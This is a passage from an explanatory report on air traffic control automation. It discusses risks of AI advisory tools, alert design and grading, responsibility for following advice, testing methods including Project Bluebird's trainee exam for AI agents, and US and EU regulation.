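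Engineers can look for unclear situations before they build a system. In December 2025, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the engineering firm Synoptix published a method for this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. The analyst first draws the work of the person and the software as two loops, each with four stages: observe, orient (make sense of the situation), decide and act. The analyst then marks every point where information passes between the loops, lists what could go wrong there, and traces the causes and consequences.

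Their example is an imaginary airport system that recommends changes to the landing order. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller and the software each work out where to fit it in. The software displays its recommended order, and the controller reads it and either accepts it or uses their own plan. The example draws on a real incident from December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

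Larwood and colleagues list three ways the display of the recommendation could fail. The recommended order may keep changing, the controller may be unable to understand it, or understanding it may take too long. Any of these could remove the benefit of the advice, even if the order is the best one.

Even a correct recommendation can delay the controller if it takes too long to check. Suppose the controller would need 40 seconds to make a plan alone. A recommendation that appears after 10 seconds and takes 20 seconds to check saves 10 seconds. If checking takes 45 seconds, the controller finishes 15 seconds later than without help. If the controller gives up after checking for 20 seconds and starts a new plan, the whole process takes 70 seconds, and the aircraft that is short of fuel waits 30 seconds longer than it would have without the recommendation.

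Such failures can also change how controllers treat later advice. After several recommendations they could not understand, controllers may stop reading new ones, which the paper calls disuse, or accept them without understanding them, which it calls misuse. Both save time in the moment, so a busy controller has a reason to do either.

The failure may occur because the data come from unusual conditions in which the software performs poorly, or because a small change in the data causes a large change in the recommendation. For instance, the software may estimate that one landing order would cause 60 seconds of delay and another 61. If new radar data change either estimate by 2 seconds, the recommendation may switch each time the screen updates. Engineers could prevent this by having the software keep its current recommendation unless another order would reduce the delay by at least 10 seconds.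 The controller would sometimes get a slightly worse order, but would have time to read it.

The method shows designers where to look for problems, but the example contains no measurements. It therefore cannot show how often a recommendation would come too late, or whether controllers would ignore a late one or accept it blindly. Answering those questions would require data such as the response times and acceptance rates from the advisory simulations described earlier.

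### Where an AI system may operate

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. In air traffic control, these might include the number of aircraft, the weather, the quality of the radar data and the separation minimum in use. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) work on defining such conditions for AI that takes on a controller's tasks.

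The night in Zurich shows what these limits would have to cover. Suppose the centre had used an AI adviser designed for a 5-mile minimum and for radar symbols matched automatically to flight plans. In fallback mode, neither condition would have held. The adviser might have continued to recommend manoeuvres that left aircraft only 5 miles apart when the rules required 7, unless it had defined limits that allowed it to stop and show the controller why.

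But if the adviser had stopped, the controller would have lost its help just as the telephones failed and the Airbus appeared. If it had been directing traffic itself, he would also have had to take over aircraft he had only been watching. Widening the software's limits would make such handovers less frequent, but it would also let the software operate in conditions where nobody has shown that it works.

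Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the user when the system approaches its limits, or making sure it also works somewhat beyond the expected conditions. They acknowledge that the software may have difficulty detecting when it is near a limit, and that checking whether the limits are right is an unsolved research problem. A failed data link is easy to detect, but a combination of weather and traffic that the software has never encountered is much harder to detect when each measurement is within its normal range.

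### Who is responsible for following or refusing advice?

Controllers are currently responsible for separation whether or not they use software. Advisory software has no authority over the traffic, so a controller who accepts its recommendation issues the clearance as their own. A controller may also refuse the recommendation, but then has to find another solution in time.

This arrangement makes clear who should act, but it does not make the controller the sole cause of any failure that follows. The BFU attributed the Überlingen collision partly to the controller's late instruction and partly to managers who had allowed one person to do several jobs at night. It identified these as causes without assigning blame or legal liability. Similarly, if a controller has 20 seconds to judge an AI recommendation based on a wrong cleared level, and the display does not show that level, the people who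 designed and approved the display have contributed to any resulting mistake.

Responsibility can also influence which advice controllers accept. After an accident, a controller who refused correct advice would have to explain a recorded decision to ignore it, while one who followed wrong advice could blame the software. If controllers expect investigators to treat the two mistakes differently, they may accept advice they doubt. No study described here has measured this effect.

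Larwood and colleagues propose, among other measures, monitoring operators for unusual patterns of accepting advice. This could reveal a controller who accepts everything without checking, or an adviser that everyone ignores. But it could also discourage controllers from refusing advice if they think managers will use the records against them. Zurich had a similar problem with its internal incident-reporting system, which some controllers avoided because they suspected that using it could lead to punishment.

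Responsibility is harder to divide when software issues clearances itself. Suppose software directs some flights in a sector while a controller directs the others, and two flights, one from each group, are on course to meet at 36,000 feet. If the controller and the software each tell their own aircraft to descend, both will descend, as happened over Überlingen. A rule could prevent this, for example by requiring the software to move its aircraft while the controller's aircraft continues as cleared. The controller would then need to see whether the software has detected the conflict and started to act, early enough to intervene if it has not.

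## How can alerts and displays be improved and tested before use?

Most proposals for better alerts would give the controller more information when the alert sounds, such as how serious or how likely the conflict is. Others would let the controller tell the software that a problem is already being handled. Researchers have tested few of these ideas with controllers, so much of the evidence comes from driving and medicine.

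### Grading alerts by severity

A graded alert changes its colour or sound with the danger. The simplest measure of danger is the time left before the predicted loss of separation. T-TSAFE, NASA's conflict-alert prototype for airspace around airports, predicts conflicts up to 120 seconds ahead. The aircraft's data block shows the time left in seconds, with the other aircraft's call sign below. The text is yellow when more than 45 seconds remain and red when fewer remain.

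The time left before separation is lost can be a poor guide to severity on its own. If an en route system used the same rule, an alert would turn red 45 seconds before separation was lost, whether two aircraft were meeting head-on or one was slowly overtaking the other. In the earlier example, however, the head-on pair would be 20 seconds from collision when separation was lost, while the overtaking pair would be ten minutes from it.

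Software could also factor in closing speed or how close the aircraft are predicted to come. It might show red only for pairs predicted to pass within 2.5 miles, which is half the separation minimum. But in the worked encounter, a 2-degree error in one aircraft's course changed the predicted closest approach to either 1.9 or 3.8 miles. An alert for that pair could switch between red and yellow as the radar picture updated.

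NASA tested the prototype at two severity settings, using traffic from earlier simulations and real terminal operations. The high-severity setting eliminated nuisance alerts caused by aircraft on visual approaches, in which the crew flies to the runway by sight. Compared with the system in service, the normal setting cut alerts involving "Mode C intruders" by more than half. These are aircraft that report their altitude but whose plans the system does not know.

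No controllers took part in those tests, so they measured the number of alerts but not how people responded. A setting that tolerates close visual traffic may also give less warning when a crew is watching the wrong aircraft, as may have happened in Washington. Before choosing such a setting, a provider would need to know how late the alert would come in cases like that.

### What controllers did with yellow and red

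*Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Detection Tool for Terminal Area* (Verma, Tang and colleagues, 2013) describes two weeks of human-in-the-loop simulations of arrivals at Los Angeles with eight recently retired controllers. The controllers used the coloured alerts to decide which problem to look at first. Every run had both colours, however, so the experiment could not show whether graded alerts made controllers faster or more accurate than a single kind of alert.

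The experiment mainly compared two versions of a cone drawn on the screen during final approach. The cone's length shows the separation an aircraft needs from the one ahead. The FAA's existing tool and the NASA prototype both coloured the cone as a warning, but at different times.

| Time until predicted breach | NASA prototype | FAA tool |
|---|---|---|
| More than 45 seconds | Yellow | No warning |
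| 24 to 45 seconds | Red | Yellow |
| Less than 24 seconds | Red | Orange |

In half of the runs, final approach controllers had the FAA's cones together with NASA's alerts in the data blocks of other aircraft. Yellow could therefore mean more than 45 seconds in one part of the screen and less than 45 seconds in another. Controllers could tell which kind of cone they were using, but the team did not test whether they misread the colours. Workload and situation awareness ratings did not differ significantly between the cones.

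The controllers could also choose the earliest point at which NASA's alerts would appear: 45, 60, 90 or 120 seconds before a conflict. They most often chose 60. Choosing 45 hid alerts with more than 45 seconds left, but a conflict that developed suddenly could still appear with much less warning. Many controllers wrongly thought that this choice would make every alert appear exactly 45 seconds before the conflict. The setting did not affect the FAA's cones.

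Participants preferred most features of NASA's cones and found it easier to locate aircraft that might lose separation. They also rated these cones higher for confidence and trust, which Verma and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-reliance. This interpretation goes further than the data, because both differences were only marginally significant and a trust rating does not show that anyone stopped checking the traffic. A better test would make the tool miss a conflict and record whether the controller found it.

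### Grading alerts by likelihood

An alert can also reflect how likely the conflict is. The US en route conflict probe uses likelihood to decide when to alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a linear scale that runs from 20 minutes before a certain conflict to 10 minutes before a very unlikely one. If p is the estimated probability, the warning time in minutes is

10 + 10p

A conflict with a probability of 50% would produce an alert 15 minutes ahead, while one with a probability of 30% would produce an alert 13 minutes ahead. During those two minutes, new radar data might show that the aircraft will pass safely. A low probability never rules out an alert, because the controller sees any conflict that the software still predicts 10 minutes ahead.

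The display could also show the likelihood. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite research in which likelihood alarms helped people divide their attention between two tasks, and driving experiments in which graded collision warnings improved steering and reduced skids. None of this work involved air traffic. The controllers whom Humm and Abate interviewed about go-arounds did not want to watch a changing percentage, so two or three grades may work better than a number.

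Such an alert is useful only if the probabilities are accurate. Of the conflicts the software rates at 30%, about 30% should end in a loss of separation if nobody acts. Controllers do act in daily traffic, so engineers would have to estimate what would have happened without the controllers' instructions. An error in that estimate would affect the probability on the screen.

### Telling the software that the problem is in hand

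Many nuisance alerts concern conflicts that the controller has already dealt with, but US systems give the controller no way to indicate this. A controller can silence a conflict alert temporarily. On terminal displays, this stops the sound and flashing but leaves the red text, and the controller can no longer suppress the alert once the aircraft have lost separation.

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin propose letting controllers record that they have resolved the conflict or that the crews are keeping clear of each other by sight. The software would keep checking in the background, and the alert would return if, for example, the predicted time to a loss of separation fell from 75 to 30 seconds.

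They would make an exception for aircraft using visual separation, whose alerts could stay silent even if the situation progressed. The Washington collision is a strong argument against a complete exception. The controller there had approved visual separation, so a silenced alert would have given no warning that the crew might not have seen the jet. It would be safer if the alert still sounded when the aircraft came much closer than crews who could see each other would normally allow.

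Facilities can also suppress conflict alerts in an area where they expect many unneeded ones. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, staff formally review 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set off an alert there, and remove the suppression if they find an alert that should have sounded. This review is a check on the practice, but it doesn't cover the other 80% of suppressed alerts.

### Sounds, speech and touch

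A sound can reach a controller who is looking elsewhere, and its pitch, tempo or timbre can convey urgency. A spoken alert can also name the problem. In the Irish experiment, the spoken word "conflict" halved the time controllers took to find the aircraft. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin would reserve speech for the most urgent alerts, because controllers already spend much of their time listening to pilots and colleagues.

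Alerts can also use shorter sounds. An "earcon" is a distinctive noise that stands for one event, like the crumpling paper some computers play when a user deletes a file. In simulated driving, such sounds produced faster reactions than conventional warnings, but drivers also braked more often when no collision was imminent. A controller who reacted too quickly might turn an aircraft into the path of another. A "spearcon" is a spoken phrase played very fast. Spearcons helped people monitor several patients at once in a medical study, and a new wind-shear alarm for controllers uses a form of one.

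The direction of a sound can lead a controller to the right screen, particularly in a tower, where people move between equipment. The handbook recommends frequencies between 500 and 3,000 hertz as the easiest to locate, but it also cites a finding that people have the most difficulty locating sounds around 2,000 hertz, which is within that range.

The recommended volume for an alert is at least 10 decibels above the noise in the room, but each alert adds to the background noise for other controllers, and background noise impairs memory and concentration. Equipment that measures the noise and adjusts the alert volume could help.

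No air traffic facility uses touch for alerts. A vibrating wristband could reach a tower controller who is away from the desk. People can recognise different rhythms of vibration, though they have trouble judging its strength. The wristband could also startle or distract the controller, so Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin want further study before anyone adopts it.

When a system has more kinds of alert, errors in one can make people distrust the others, a risk that tests of a single alert would miss. In experiments the handbook cites, people worked with eight signals, one of which made errors. They quickly lost trust in the other seven, although those were perfectly reliable.

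### The FAA's design rules for advice

The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) covers tools that recommend solutions, which need different rules from alarms. Zingale and Woroch advise designers to show how reliable a recommendation is, what it takes into account and under what conditions it becomes less reliable. The display should also show whether the tool is working normally. In Zurich, this would have shown the controller that the visual conflict alert was off.

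Two of the rules are that a tool should offer one recommendation when its reliability is high and several when it is low, and that it should recommend nothing less than 70% reliable. The first rule draws on a study in which people with no air traffic experience rerouted simulated flights around bad weather and congestion. They did better with one recommendation when the tool was reliable and with several when it was not.

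Poor advice did little harm in that study when people had time to check it. Performance was worst when the tool was unreliable and the workload was high. Under high workload, people who had learned when the tool was likely to be wrong did better than those who had not. These results support telling users about a tool's weaknesses, but the participants were choosing routes rather than separating aircraft.

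The 70% rule is also hard to apply to conflicts. In the FAA's 1992 simulation, controllers judged 75% of the suggestions acceptable, which would meet the rule, yet six of the eight said they would not use the program because it was unreliable. A poor route may delay a flight by several minutes, but a bad turn may cause a second conflict, so the required reliability should depend on the consequences of an error and the time available to catch it.

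### What the FAA has answered since Washington

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) based its call for better alerts on 11 accidents, of which ten apparently involved aircraft flown into the ground and only one a mid-air collision. In February 2026, the NTSB asked the FAA for conflict alerts that reflect severity (A-26-20), one of its 33 recommendations to the agency after the Washington collision.

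The FAA's replies became public on 18 May. The Air Current reported that the agency considered seven recommendations complete and planned to complete more than half by the end of 2027. The agency said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many others. It promised an update on all of them by 31 May 2027.

In September the NTSB classified 11 of the FAA's 33 replies as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The NTSB uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long to act (Airways Magazine, *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*). Press coverage has concentrated on cockpit traffic displays and does not make clear what the FAA answered on conflict alerts, or whether that answer is among the 11.

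The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to set up a task force on conflict alerts, with controllers and human factors experts among its members. The task force would have a year to report, or 18 months with an extension. The FAA would then have eight months to produce a two-year plan, including controller training and a list of airports to upgrade first. Even without an extension, this schedule would take about three years and eight months.

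The House-passed text on GovInfo still included the task force. The House and Senate had competing aviation safety bills, and in December 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement between the four committees involved. The FAA would be legally required to convene the task force only if the agreed text keeps it and becomes law.

### Testing with paper, and with a person playing the AI

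Designers can find some problems before they write any software. In a cognitive walkthrough, they go through a task step by step with a group of controllers and ask at each point what the controller would look at and do. A walkthrough could have revealed that "45 seconds" had two plausible meanings in the NASA tool. It would not show whether a controller handling 15 aircraft has time to read the display.

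In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a controller works with what looks like an automated tool while a hidden person decides how it responds. The University of York's *How can we assure the safety of automated decision-making tools* describes a project to try this for air traffic control, because full simulations need special facilities and skilled staff. The team has interviewed controllers and held workshops on likely scenarios, and it next plans to let controllers use paper and digital prototypes. It has not yet reported results.

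The method suits tests of confusing displays. For example, the hidden person can change a recommendation while the controller is reading it, and the team can see whether the controller notices. The method is less suited to testing badly timed alerts, because the hidden person may respond more slowly or less consistently than the software. A script with fixed delays would help. The hidden person's mistakes also tend to be ones people typically make, so a test could miss the strange errors of a learned model unless the designers had already recorded some and put them in the script.

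### What a simulation with controllers can miss

Human-in-the-loop simulation comes closest to real work because licensed controllers have to read the display, talk to pilots and handle other traffic at the same time. It can reveal an alert that interrupts a more urgent task or leaves too little time for a solution, but it is a poor way to measure rare failures.

Suppose controllers misread one in every 100 critical alerts. A simulation with 30 critical alerts would then have a 74% chance of showing no misreadings (0.99^30). With 300 alerts, the chance falls to about 5%. But if the same eight people receive all 300, the results are weak evidence about controllers who differ from those eight.

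Researchers make conflicts far more frequent in simulations than in real traffic so that they get enough alerts. The 1992 simulation produced about 21 alerts an hour, while the West African system recorded about one a day. In the Los Angeles simulation, controllers sometimes prevented conflicts so well that observers and the people playing pilots had to create more. Participants who expect conflicts watch for them, and will probably respond faster than a controller who has seen nothing unusual for weeks.

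Long quiet runs with a single unexpected conflict would be more realistic, but each would yield only one measurement. A new alert could also run silently in daily traffic, as suggested earlier for go-around predictions. This would show how often the alert would sound unnecessarily, over many more hours than any simulation, but not how controllers would respond.

### Giving software the trainee's exam

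Project Bluebird instead tests the AI's own competence at the job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, gives to new trainees. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises. They then take three unseen 30-minute exam exercises while instructors watch and write reports. A certified assessor uses the reports to grade each competency, and a candidate must be satisfactory in all of them.

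| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Met |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Below standard | Met | Met | Met |

Hawk, the rule-based agent, improved after its developers read the assessor's comments. In January it left aircraft at the wrong levels when they reached the next sector, and in August all were at the agreed levels. The paper describes only one set of three exam exercises, so the second round probably reused them, and part of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

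Neither agent failed on safety by letting aircraft get too close. The assessor reported no losses of separation for Falcon, the agent that calculates efficient plans, but several situations in which it had not "ensured" safety. Trainees learn to give clearances that remain safe even if they issue no further instruction and the aircraft do not perform as expected. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. An agent might clear the first aircraft for the whole climb because it predicts that the climb will be fast enough, but if the aircraft climbs slowly, the two will be in conflict. A trainee should stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until it has passed.

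Counting losses of separation alone would not have revealed this weakness. The weakness also matters for alerts, because a controller supervising such an agent would depend on a warning whenever an aircraft performed worse than predicted.

To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement. It is well above chance, and instructors agreed about as strongly on agents' runs as on trainees'. But they still disagreed enough that one instructor's opinion would not be a safe basis for a pass.

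The exam can show that an agent acts too late, because timely clearances are part of the standard, but it cannot show whether a controller would understand the agent. The agents send instructions through a software connection instead of speaking, the simulator updates the flight strips for them, and the team has left communication and human factors for later. An agent could therefore pass all four competencies even if the controller working beside it cannot tell whether it has detected a conflict.

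### What is binding and what is advice

In the European Union, binding rules require air traffic service providers to assess the safety of a change to their equipment or procedures before making it. These rules cover AI tools as well as conventional equipment such as radar. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added guidance on machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to work out what explanation users need and when, given the urgency of the situation, and to plan for mistakes by people and software.

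In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal provisions on trustworthy AI, including human factors, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt them to particular parts of aviation. Proposals are not binding, and even after adoption, much of this kind of material describes one accepted way to comply with the law. A provider may use another method if it can show that the method works as well.

In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, so one part of the agency oversees another. Its internal safety rules require a documented risk assessment before a significant change to the air traffic system, so lawmakers asked for one when the FAA introduced SMART. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI favours gradual introduction and treats software that keeps learning in service differently from software that has finished learning. The roadmap sets out principles but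 does not specify tests that a display or alert must pass.

The FAA-funded handbooks are also advice. The 2019 handbook states that it is not certification policy, and the alert handbook gives its authors' views, not the agency's. The FAA must reply to an NTSB recommendation but does not have to act on it.

British law sets out what a trainee controller must learn, but the exam that Bluebird borrowed has legal force only for people, so passing it does not give an agent the right to direct traffic. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss with the British regulator whether the exam could lead to a formal standard for software.
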